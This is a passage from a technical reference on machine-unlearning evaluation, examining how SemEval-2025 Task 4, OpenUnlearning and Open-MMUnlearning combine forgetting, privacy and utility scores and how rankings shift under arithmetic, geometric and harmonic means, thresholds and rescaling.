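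The next table uses these results to show how the competition's formula behaves when indiscernibility replaces F as the measure of forgetting. The two accuracy ratios stay the same. The scores were calculated for this reference from rounded figures, and the model is again ResNet-18. UTKFace is the closest match to the competition because its task is to predict age groups from faces.

| Method | UTKFace: indiscernibility | UTKFace: accuracy ratios multiplied | UTKFace: score | CIFAR-100: indiscernibility | CIFAR-100: accuracy ratios multiplied | CIFAR-100: score |
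|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Masked-Small-Gradients | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Convolution-Transpose | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
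| Repeated-Noise-Injection | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The competition winner comes last on UTKFace and third on CIFAR-100. In both cases utility largely determines the order, because almost every method scores close to the maximum for forgetting under the simple attack. The formula is the same as in the competition, but a different factor has more effect on the ranking. The two rankings aren't a direct test of the competition's result, since Cadet and colleagues used different data and retuned every method for their own criteria.

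The time limit could also change the outcome. If the limit is 20% of retraining time, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen meets it on one of the five datasets tested with ResNet-18, Masked-Small-Gradients on two and Convolution-Transpose on four. If the limit is 10%, they meet it on one, zero and three datasets. Cadet and colleagues chose the methods' settings without a time limit, so faster versions may exist, but they might forget less or lose more accuracy.

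## SemEval-2025 Task 4: an average with a disqualification threshold

SemEval-2025 Task 4, a later unlearning competition, averaged scores for forgetting, privacy and utility instead of multiplying them. An average lets good scores on two components make up for a very bad score on the third, so the organisers added a threshold. On the larger of their two models, they refused to rank any entry that lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on a general knowledge test, and this rule decided who won.

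The competition was part of SemEval, a yearly workshop where research teams compete on language tasks. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise three kinds of documents: short stories written by another language model, biographies of invented people with fake phone and social security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of the documents formed the forget set and the rest formed the retain set.

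The organisers received over 100 submissions from 26 teams. As in the NeurIPS competition, teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on data the teams hadn't seen. With that data, a team could have trained a fresh model on the retain set. Each team could submit up to five programs, and only the best one that finished in time and met the threshold counted.

### How the score works

The final score is a plain average of three components:

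final score = (task aggregate + membership-inference score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task aggregate is a harmonic mean of 12 measures. For each kind of document, the organisers tested whether the model could complete a passage and whether it could answer questions about the content, on both the forget set and the retain set. They scored passages with ROUGE-L, the measure of overlapping wording that TOFU also uses, and answers by exact match. On the forget set they subtracted the result from 1, so higher is always better. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, had these results on the 7B model:

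| Test | Stories | Invented biographies | Real biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, passages | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.979 |
| Forget set, questions | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Retain set, passages | 0.493 | 0.995 | 0.556 |
| Retain set, questions | 0.758 | 0.990 | 0.844 |

The reciprocals of these 12 numbers add up to 14.51, and 12 / 14.51 = 0.827, which matches the published task aggregate. An arithmetic mean would give 0.873 (calculated for this reference). The difference comes mostly from the two low scores for completing retained passages. A small improvement on the lowest of the 12 would raise the task aggregate about four times as much as the same improvement on the highest. (Anyone who repeats this for the teams ZJUKLAB and YNU will find that each one's row gives the other's task aggregate, so the published table has probably swapped them.)

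The membership-inference score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so it falls from 1 when the AUC is 0.5 (chance level) to 0 when the AUC is 0 or 1. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25.

If a model scores zero on any of the 12 measures, its task aggregate is zero, but the other two components can still give it a respectable final score. This happened with gradient ascent, which only makes the forget set less probable. In tests on the same data, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *LUME* that the method destroyed the model's memory of the retain set along with the forget set, and reduced MMLU accuracy more than any other method tested. In the competition, its task aggregate was zero, but its final score was 0.394 because the membership inference attack no longer worked and a ruined model can still get some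 MMLU questions right by guessing.

The organisers introduced the threshold to exclude "trivial solutions". The original 7B model had an MMLU accuracy of 0.494, and submissions had to retain at least 75% of that (0.371).

### Who won on the larger model

The table lists the five teams that the organisers report for the 7B model, plus two entries below the threshold. One is SHA256, a team the organisers disqualified. The other is a gradient ascent baseline, which Agrawal and Huang (2025) list beside their own result in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*.

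| Entry | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | excluded |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 1 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 2 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | baseline |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 4 |
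| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 5 |

Without the threshold, SHA256 would have won with a model that performs little better than random guessing, and gradient ascent would have beaten the fourth-place team.

The threshold probably affected the lower places too. *NeuroReset*, by Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, reports a final score of 0.420 and an honorary mention, and Srivasthav P and Garlapati (2025) report 0.409. Both scores are higher than Mr. Snuffleupagus's 0.376, but neither entry is among the five listed. The most likely reason is that their MMLU accuracy was too low, since the organisers say they disqualified a handful of teams for this.

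MMLU accuracy has a stated weight of one third, but it has almost no effect on the ranking of entries that pass the threshold. The five ranked teams' accuracies differ by at most 0.049, which is worth 0.016 in the final score, while their membership-inference scores range from 0 to 0.847. Dropping MMLU from the average would leave their order unchanged.

### The same results under other formulas

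The next table shows scores recalculated for this reference. The last column is also an arithmetic mean, but with MMLU rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the original model scores 1. The harmonic mean is listed as zero when any component is zero, because it approaches zero as a component does.

| Entry | Arithmetic (official) | Geometric | Harmonic | Arithmetic, MMLU rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
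| SHA256 | **0.711** | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.653 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.706 | **0.677** | **0.646** | **0.822** |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.487 | 0.277 | 0.125 | 0.633 |
| YNU | 0.470 | 0.370 | 0.281 | 0.578 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0 | 0 | 0.330 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.376 | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.535 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.326 | 0 | 0 | 0.481 |

AILS-NTUA comes first under every formula except the official one without its threshold, where SHA256 leads by a tiny margin. Raising MMLU's weight from 33.3% to 35.4%, and splitting the rest equally between the other metrics, would put AILS-NTUA ahead there too.

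The places behind the winner depend more on the formula. Under the geometric mean, ZJUKLAB falls from second to fourth among the five ranked teams because its membership-inference score is close to zero. Under the harmonic mean, Mr. Snuffleupagus moves up from fourth to second. It was the worst of the five at forgetting and retaining the documents, but none of its scores was as low as its rivals' 0.048 and 0.139.

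The geometric and harmonic means are too sensitive to scores near zero. ZJUKLAB's membership inference score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC 0.024 away from one end of the scale. If it had been 0.057 away, the geometric mean would have put the team back in second place, and small changes in the test data could easily produce that difference. The organisers also report that most teams scored close to zero on membership inference. Under either mean, most teams' final scores would therefore have been close to zero, and a noisy measurement would have been the main thing separating them. iShumei-Chinchunmei, which kept nearly all of its model's MMLU accuracy, would have tied with gradient ascent.

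### A floor at chance level

Rescaling MMLU changes the outcome because guessing alone scores about 0.25 on the official scale. A model that loses everything it knew falls from 0.494 to about 0.25, which lowers its final score by only 0.081. Going from the worst possible membership-inference result to a perfect one raises the final score by 0.333, so a team could give up all of its model's general knowledge to achieve that and still end up with a much higher final score.

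Percentages of raw accuracy also understate the loss, because they include the 0.25 that a model would score on MMLU by guessing. Agrawal and Huang write that their 7B model's MMLU accuracy fell by 46%, from 0.509 on their measurement to 0.275. The part above chance fell from 0.259 to 0.025, a loss of about 90%. For the same reason, the model could meet the threshold of 75% of its original accuracy while keeping only about half of its accuracy above chance.

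With MMLU rescaled, the plain average ranks AILS-NTUA first without a threshold, and gradient ascent drops below all five ranked teams. Much of the need for a threshold therefore came from skipping normalisation. Even dividing each accuracy by the original model's, as the NeurIPS organisers did with their retain model, would have put AILS-NTUA first.

Rescaling doesn't fully replace the threshold, though. SHA256 would still come second, ahead of ZJUKLAB, with a model that had lost nine tenths of its above-chance MMLU score. Anyone who considers that unacceptable still needs a threshold or a formula that lets high scores make up less for low ones. Rescaling also produces the same ranking as giving MMLU a 67% weight in the average of raw scores, and people who want the three components to count equally could reasonably object to that.

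Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combine a chance-level floor with multiplication. They test whether models forget dangerous knowledge, and rescale MMLU accuracy R like this:

rescaled utility = (R − 0.25) / 0.75, with negative results set to zero

Atil and colleagues multiply the result by a measure of forgetting, so a model that only guesses on MMLU scores zero however much it has forgotten. Two entries in their results score 0.00, including their own method on Llama 3.1-8B, while the untouched Llama model scores 0.29. The formula therefore puts the ruined models at the bottom without a threshold. Its weakness is that the untouched model gets more than a quarter of the maximum score despite having forgotten nothing. This happens because forgetting is measured against perfect accuracy on the dangerous questions, which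 gives a model credit for questions it never knew how to answer.

On the SemEval results, multiplying the three components with this floor puts AILS-NTUA first of the six teams, Mr. Snuffleupagus second, YNU and SHA256 practically tied for third, and ZJUKLAB fifth (calculated for this reference). The floor penalizes SHA256 more than rescaling alone does, but multiplication again makes ZJUKLAB's rank depend almost entirely on one membership inference attack.

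### The smaller model

The organisers set no threshold for the 1B model, because its MMLU accuracy was already close to chance before any unlearning.

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
| SHA256 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| Atyaephyra | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.586 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
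| ZJUKLAB | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.483 |

MMLU adds between 0.081 and 0.083 to every final score, so its contribution is almost constant. The geometric and harmonic means give the same order as the official score (calculated for this reference). The ranking is stable partly because MMLU barely affects it and the other two components have no values near zero.

Normalisation wouldn't make a component like this useful. Agrawal and Huang describe their 1B model as keeping 88% of its original accuracy, but 0.243 is no better than guessing. If chance were set to zero, four of the five teams would score below zero and the fifth exactly zero. The original model's accuracy was about 0.27, so only 0.02 separates chance from perfect preservation. A threshold at 75% of the original accuracy would have been useless as well, because random guessing would beat the resulting cutoff of about 0.20. The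 organisers needed an easier utility test for the small model, one on which the original model scored well above chance.

### What the threshold achieved

The threshold influenced what teams submitted. Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried their forgetting method without training on the retain set. On the 7B model, this gave an almost perfect membership-inference score of 0.99 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.229. They report a final score of 0.54 for such runs, but their tables seem to use the overall average in place of the task aggregate and then average again. The task aggregate was zero, so the official formula gives about 0.41 (calculated for this reference). Even the corrected score is higher than the 0.326 their official entry received on the hidden data. They discarded these runs because losing so much MMLU accuracy contradicted the organisers' criteria.

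Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) make a more general argument for thresholds in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They unlearned questions from models that read images and text, and compared the 234 resulting models with retain models. They ranked six methods by how few forgotten questions the models still answered, and again by how close the models were to the retain model. At the gentlest training setting, the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.96 on another. At the most aggressive setting, the rankings were fully or almost fully reversed, with a tau of −1.00 and −0.87, because the methods that seemed to forget most had badly damaged the model and left it furthest from the retain model.

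Khan and colleagues separate models with a retained accuracy of at least 0.70 from collapsed models, which fall below it. Answering fewer questions about the material they were meant to forget is usually a good sign in the first group and a bad sign in the second. A weighted average can't express this difference, because raising a component either always raises the score or always lowers it.

### What it costs

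A threshold also means that a tiny difference in accuracy can disqualify an entry. One with an MMLU accuracy of 0.372 keeps its full score, while one with 0.370 is disqualified, although the two models are practically the same. SHA256 seems to have fallen below the threshold unexpectedly. When Agrawal and Huang trained the same early layers of the 7B model on the public data, MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.410 and 0.477. They think their method overfit because the hidden dataset was about twice as large. Allowing each team five programs reduced the risk somewhat, since a team could include a cautious version in case the others were disqualified.

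The result can depend on the threshold, and nothing in the task requires it to be 75% or 90% of the original accuracy. Any threshold between 0.276 and 0.436 would have produced the same ranking of these six teams, so the choice of 75% made no difference here. But at 90%, AILS-NTUA would have missed the threshold by less than 0.002 and ZJUKLAB would have won.

A threshold also gives teams a reason to aim just above it. The organisers saw two clusters of MMLU accuracies, one on each side of 0.371, with most submissions above it. They suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before accuracy fell too low. A threshold is partly meant to have that effect, and the leaders at least weren't just above it, since all five ranked teams cleared it by 0.065 or more. The weakness is that the official average gives so little credit for MMLU accuracy above the threshold that a team gains more by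 giving up its spare accuracy to forget more.

A ranking is not very informative when hardly any method meets a requirement. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning in AI agents, which use tools and look things up as well as answering questions. Its score credits forgetting only if the agent remains usable. None of the 20 published methods tested demonstrably removed a secret that a model had learned in training. Only one intervention, which corrupts the model's input, made the agent forget selectively. The top-ranked method also changed from one base model to another, so the widespread failure is more informative than which method ranked first.

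Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to fix it in advance and report how moving it would change the results. Khan and colleagues did both with another threshold. They required the original model to answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget set than the retain model, because a smaller gap leaves little to unlearn. They excluded one model that missed the threshold by a point instead of changing the rule after seeing the result. They also excluded a whole benchmark with a gap of 12.7 points, and state that it would have passed with a threshold of 12.

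### What the second-placed team said about the metrics

The membership-inference score caused most of the drop in ZJUKLAB's final score between the public and hidden data. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged two unlearned models, one that had forgotten too much and one that had forgotten too little. On the public data, the attack had an AUC of 0.022 on the first model, 0.818 on the second and 0.501 on the merged model, which gave the merged model a membership-inference score of 0.997 and a final score of 0.806. On the hidden data, the task aggregate and MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the membership-inference score fell to 0.048 and the final score to 0.487.

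Over-unlearning seems a more likely explanation for ZJUKLAB's 0.048 than the organisers' view that some information remained in the model. The formula gives the same score for AUCs of 0.024 and 0.976, but ZJUKLAB's high task aggregate on the hidden data is closer to that of the model that had forgotten too much (0.968) than to that of the other model (0.659). A signed membership-inference score, like the one in MUSE, would have distinguished the two explanations.

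This is difficult partly because a model can overshoot the ideal value. In *LUME*, the AUC for a method that combines forgetting with training on the retain set began at 1, fell to 0.5, and kept falling after the seventh round of training. A team using such a method has to stop training at the right time for data it can't see. Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the public and hidden data explain their own drop.

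They also question whether 0.5 is the right target. When they ran the attack on the publicly available 7B model, before the organisers' extra training, the AUC was 0.46. A method that restored exactly this value would score 0.92 under the competition's formula. It would therefore lose 0.027 in the final score for matching a model that had never memorised the documents, a small penalty but larger than the gap between ZJUKLAB and YNU. Khan and colleagues found a stronger form of the same problem. In one of their set-ups, an attack distinguished the forget set from unseen questions better on the retain model than on the original model, so rewarding closeness to chance would have favoured the original model, which hadn't forgotten anything.

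ROUGE-L has a different weakness. A long answer can reveal someone's email address and still score well for forgetting if it shares few words with the expected text.

The most serious criticism concerns utility. The unlearned ZJUKLAB model often answered questions with only a string of sixes, including one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Xu and colleagues wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of the forget set, and the model's score on them fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Yet its MMLU accuracy in the same local tests was 0.480, far above the threshold. A model only has to choose between four options on MMLU, so its accuracy may not reflect damage to its ability to write an answer. The organisers heard that the winning model had a similar fault, producing "garbage tokens" in response to certain prompts.

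## OpenUnlearning and Open-MMUnlearning: the same methods ranked first and last

Privacy attacks affect the ranking even more in OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues' 2025 testing framework. GradDiff makes correct answers in the forget set less probable while training on the retain set. It ranks last of eight methods when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. In Open-MMUnlearning, a 2026 framework for models that handle both images and text, GradDiff ties for first, and a model that has unlearned nothing ranks above three of the ten methods.

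### How OpenUnlearning computes its score

Dorna and colleagues write that they follow SemEval's ranking procedure, and they score the same three things: forgetting, privacy and utility. But SemEval took a plain average of the three, while they take a harmonic mean (HM), and each of the three is itself a harmonic mean:

- forgetting = HM(1 − extraction strength, 1 − exact memorisation, 1 − paraphrased probability, 1 − truth ratio)
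- privacy = HM(scores against four membership inference attacks)
- utility = HM(TOFU's model utility, fluency)
- composite score = HM(forgetting, privacy, utility)

The paper calls the first component "memorization", although a higher score means less memorization. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's words that the model predicts correctly, and paraphrased probability is the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer. The truth ratio, unlike TOFU's, is the probability of a correct answer divided by the combined probability of a correct and a wrong one, so a model that assigns both the same probability gets 0.5.

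All four attacks use the probabilities a model assigns to a text. One averages them over the whole text, one adjusts that average for how far the text can be compressed, and the other two use only the least expected words. A method gets a full score when an attack does as well on its model as on the retain model, and a lower score when the attack does better or worse. This avoids SemEval's assumption that the ideal AUC is always 0.5.

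A classifier measures fluency by detecting gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. Dorna and colleagues also scale the metrics by the original model's results, so the original model's utility is 1.00.

Nesting harmonic means is the same as taking one weighted harmonic mean of all the bottom-level scores. Apart from the scaling, each of the four forgetting metrics and each of the four attacks has a weight of 1/12. Fluency, which is measured by one gibberish detector, has a weight of 1/6, as much as all nine numbers in TOFU's model utility together. Its stated weight is therefore nine times that of, for example, the probability of correct answers about real authors.

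### Last with privacy, first without it

The comparison uses a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Besides GradDiff, it includes NPO and SimNPO, a simplified variant that doesn't need the original model as a reference. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on material it should forget towards a random direction. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the correct word made less likely. AltPO teaches it plausible alternative answers, and IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach it to say "I don't know".

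The next table combines the paper's main results with the appendix's alternative ranking, which leaves out privacy. The arithmetic means were calculated for this reference.

| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic, all three | Harmonic, without privacy | Arithmetic, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 (printed) | 0.77 |
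| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | **0.53** | 0.49 | **0.65** |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | **0.87** | 0.59 |

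When the score leaves out privacy, SimNPO falls from first to sixth and GradDiff rises from last to first. Kendall's tau between the two printed rankings is −0.43 (calculated for this reference), so they disagree on more pairs of methods than they agree on.

Without privacy in the score, the methods rank in exactly the order of their forgetting scores. Utility doesn't affect the order, because all but one of the methods keep at least 78% of the original model's utility, while forgetting ranges from 0.08 to 0.97. When the score includes privacy, the ranking is close to the order of their privacy scores. A method with a privacy score of 0.06 can't get more than about 0.16 overall, even with perfect forgetting and utility.

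The arithmetic mean keeps SimNPO in first place but puts GradDiff second. GradDiff's privacy score of nearly zero removes at most a third of the total, and its forgetting score makes up for most of that. SemEval's formula would therefore have ranked GradDiff much higher than the formula that replaced it. Adding a threshold like SemEval's, which requires 75% of the original utility, would still leave GradDiff in the ranking and would exclude RMU.

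Some scores in the harmonic ranking are too close for the order to mean much. SimNPO leads RMU by 0.01, and raising forgetting's weight from 33% to 35% would reverse them. AltPO, IdkNLL, NPO and IdkDPO are so close that rounding their privacy scores to two decimals hides their true order. Despite their similar scores, IdkNLL forgets too little and AltPO forgets too much, twice as much as the retain model by the same measure.

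The privacy scores also come from some of the paper's least reliable metrics. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 60 models, half of which had learned the facts to be forgotten. They also checked whether each metric's results held up when the model's parameters were stored less precisely or the model was briefly retrained on the forget set. Extraction strength had the best overall score, 0.85. Three of the four privacy attacks ranked last, scoring 0.61 to 0.67. They were good at identifying which models had learned the facts, but their results changed too easily when the models were altered in these ways. Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on these attacks alone, yet the attacks affect the paper's ranking more than anything else does.

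The choice of forgetting metrics also depended on a formula. Dorna and colleagues kept the four knowledge metrics with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and robustness. We calculated that if they had used an arithmetic mean, word overlap with a reworded answer would have replaced paraphrased probability.

### Rewarding a model for overshooting

Once a model has forgotten enough, suppressing correct answers further raises its forgetting score but lowers its privacy score, because the model moves away from the retain model.

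GradDiff's forgetting score of 0.97 can't come from lack of knowledge alone. The score is a harmonic mean of four numbers, so each must be at least 0.89, which means GradDiff's truth ratio is at most 0.11 (ignoring the scaling). A model with no information about the answer would be near 0.5. GradDiff's model must consistently assign higher probability to the wrong answers, which it could hardly do without retaining some information about which answers were right.

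A broken model can also get perfect forgetting scores. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with plain gradient ascent to forget TOFU's authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, it repeated "always" over and over. This answer scored 0.00 on probability, word overlap and truth ratio, the best possible result on all three. OpenUnlearning's fluency measure is meant to catch such cases, but GradDiff's utility of 0.79 shows that a model can overshoot a long way and still write readable text.

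Even the retain model, which is the ideal, scores only 0.58, almost entirely because its guesses count as remaining knowledge and lower its forgetting score. The appendix also gives 0.58 for the score without privacy, but a forgetting score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99 give 0.47. The authors probably copied the figure from the main table. With the corrected value, six of the eight methods score higher than the retain model when privacy is left out.

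The simplest repair is to score forgetting by its distance from the retain model. Suppose a method gets 1 for matching the retain model's 0.31, and its score falls in a straight line to 0 at either end of the scale. The harmonic mean of this new score and utility, still without any privacy attack, gives the following ranking (calculated for this reference):

| Method | Forgetting, as closeness to the retain model | Harmonic mean with utility |
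|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| IdkDPO | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AltPO | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| IdkNLL | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| GradDiff | 0.04 | 0.08 |

SimNPO is first again and GradDiff last. Leaving out privacy therefore puts GradDiff first only if the forgetting score also has no upper target. The repaired score doesn't replace the privacy attacks, though, because it puts NPO level with UNDIAL even though NPO's privacy score is only 0.06.

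*AI Engram* (2026) rescales one of its metrics, exact memorisation, by the gap between the original model and the retain model, so that 0 means behaving exactly like the retain model. This removes the credit for overshooting the retain model only if the composite score also counts values beyond 0 as errors.

A method can also overshoot and still match the retain model's composite score. *Spectral Unlearning* reuses OpenUnlearning's three-part score, and one of its methods ties with the retain model at 0.74 on a 3-billion-parameter model with TOFU's 5% forget set. The method scores 0.72 for forgetting and 0.85 for privacy, while the retain model scores 0.64 and 1.00, so the extra forgetting offsets the lower privacy. The paper concludes from the tie that the two are indistinguishable under its metrics. If the forgetting score were capped at the retain model's level, the method would score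 0.71 (calculated for this reference).

### Tuning on two components and ranking on three

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, the same formula that puts GradDiff first. The main ranking therefore used the version of each method that did best on a score that leaves out privacy.

An invented example shows what this can do. A method has two possible settings, and the table gives its results with each.

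| Setting | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score used for tuning | Score used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Tuning selects the strong setting, and the method finishes second to last in the main ranking. With the gentle setting it would have come first, ahead of SimNPO.

Something similar may have happened to GradDiff and NPO. *Spectral Unlearning* reports privacy scores of 0.78 for GradDiff and 0.87 for NPO when they are trained with the usual optimiser, on a model of the same size with TOFU's 10% forget set. Their composite scores are 0.57 and 0.69, close to the retain model's 0.72. The two papers' numbers aren't fully comparable. The retain model's forgetting score is 0.65 in one and 0.31 in the other, probably partly because of the scaling. But neither method always gets a privacy score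 near zero.

SimNPO may have benefited from the limits of its search. Its selected version had a forgetting score of 0.32 and a utility of 1.00. From there, one more point of forgetting would have raised the tuning score as much as almost ten points of utility, so a setting with a forgetting score of 0.42 and a utility of only 0.60 would have scored higher. None of the 24 combinations that the paper lists for SimNPO can have reached those scores, or tuning would have selected it. With a wider search, tuning might have pushed SimNPO past the retain model as well.

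The case for tuning without the privacy scores is practical, since they need a retain model. A ranking of methods tuned this way is useful for seeing which ones are likely to turn out private when nobody can check, but it doesn't show which one can achieve the best balance. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on which metrics to use for tuning and which for the final ranking. They also warn that different ranking schemes "can produce very different rankings", and leave open which one is best. They have published all the unlearned models, so others can score them again.

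Some later work has also dropped privacy from the final score. Li and colleagues follow OpenUnlearning on TOFU but rank methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone. On the 1-billion-parameter model with the 10% forget set, SimNPO comes last of seven methods with 0.47, just behind GradDiff with 0.52. The missing privacy component explains only part of this fall, because SimNPO also forgot too little in these runs. Its forgetting score is 0.35, well below the retain model's 0.58.

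### Open-MMUnlearning: a plain average for models that see

*Open-MMUnlearning* tests ten methods on models that answer questions about pictures of people. It returns to the arithmetic mean, with three equally weighted components:

- Forgetting averages five parts: how badly the model answers questions about the people it should forget, a truth ratio, the improbability of the correct answer, and two measures of how closely its probabilities match those of a retain model.
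- Utility averages performance on the people it should remember and on seven general tests of understanding images.
- Robustness averages resistance to attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. These include changing or retraining the model, manipulating its input, and running five membership inference attacks.

The harmonic means in the last column were calculated for this reference. GD is another name for GradDiff, and GA is plain gradient ascent.

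| Model or method | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Arithmetic (published) | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Retain model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | **0.647** | **0.612** |
| GD | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | **0.647** | 0.589 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 | 0.592 |
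| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.585 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| KL | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.566 |
| GA | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.318 |

GD ties for first place with MIP-Editor, which edits only the chains of neurons that carry the information to be forgotten. GD, MIP-Editor and UNDIAL all beat the retain model. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, beats KL, GA and SMFA.

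Under the harmonic mean, MIP-Editor stays first and GD falls to fifth because its utility is lower. GA drops below SMFA into last place, which better reflects how badly GA damaged the model. The main problem remains, because MIP-Editor and UNDIAL still score higher than the retain model, and the original model now beats four methods instead of three.

The reference models, one with no unlearning and one with perfect unlearning, are only 0.016 apart on the published score, while the top eight methods span 0.030. The score is therefore of little use for comparing the methods in between.

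The breakdown of the forgetting component shows why. The original model does better than the retain model on four of its five parts, and worse only on the probability of correct answers (0.499 against 0.254, where lower is better). The original model fills in 13.5% of the blanks in sentences about the people it should forget, against 12.5% for the retain model, and its classification accuracy on them is 38.8% against 36.7%. On a second set of questions about the same people, the retain model's classification accuracy is 13 points higher. The original model had apparently learned too little about these people for anyone to measure whether a method removed that knowledge. Khan and colleagues required a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two reference models, so they would probably have excluded this comparison.

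The two measures of similarity to a retain model also have odd values. The retain model's distances from the reference are 0.150 and 0.337, although a model's distance from itself should be zero. The paper may have compared it with a second retain model, but MIP-Editor's distances are smaller, at 0.060 and 0.252. If both of the retain model's distances were zero, its composite score would be 0.671, above every method (calculated for this report). The original model would still score above three of the methods.

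GD seems to have earned its high forgetting score by losing the ability to answer classification questions about anyone, not just the people it should forget. Its classification accuracy on those people fell to 4.1%, far below the retain model's 36.7%. But on one of the two groups of people it should remember, its accuracy fell to 0.9%, compared with 41.5% for the retain model. The forgetting component counts this loss as success. The loss does lower GD's utility, but good results on the general image tests keep it at 0.400.

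GA is the extreme case. It scores zero on six of the seven general tests but has the second-highest forgetting score and the highest robustness score. A model that can't answer anything also reveals nothing, so it scores well on two of the three components. GA's composite score is 92% of the original model's.

*Open-MMUnlearning* warns that GA's apparent robustness may partly reflect a general inability to answer, that the ranking depends on the formula, and that an arithmetic mean lets a strong component offset a weak one. It advises readers to treat small differences as descriptive. That advice applies to first place too, because most scores on the general tests are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each test has only about 50 questions. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

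Leaving robustness out of tuning mattered less than leaving out privacy did in OpenUnlearning. The researchers picked each method's settings by the average of forgetting and utility, on which GD leads with 0.591, followed by UNDIAL with 0.588 and MIP-Editor with 0.584. Adding robustness to the average brings MIP-Editor into the tie. Even without robustness, the chosen versions of the weakest methods, KL, GA and SMFA, scored below the original model, so by the researchers' own criterion it would have been better not to unlearn at all.

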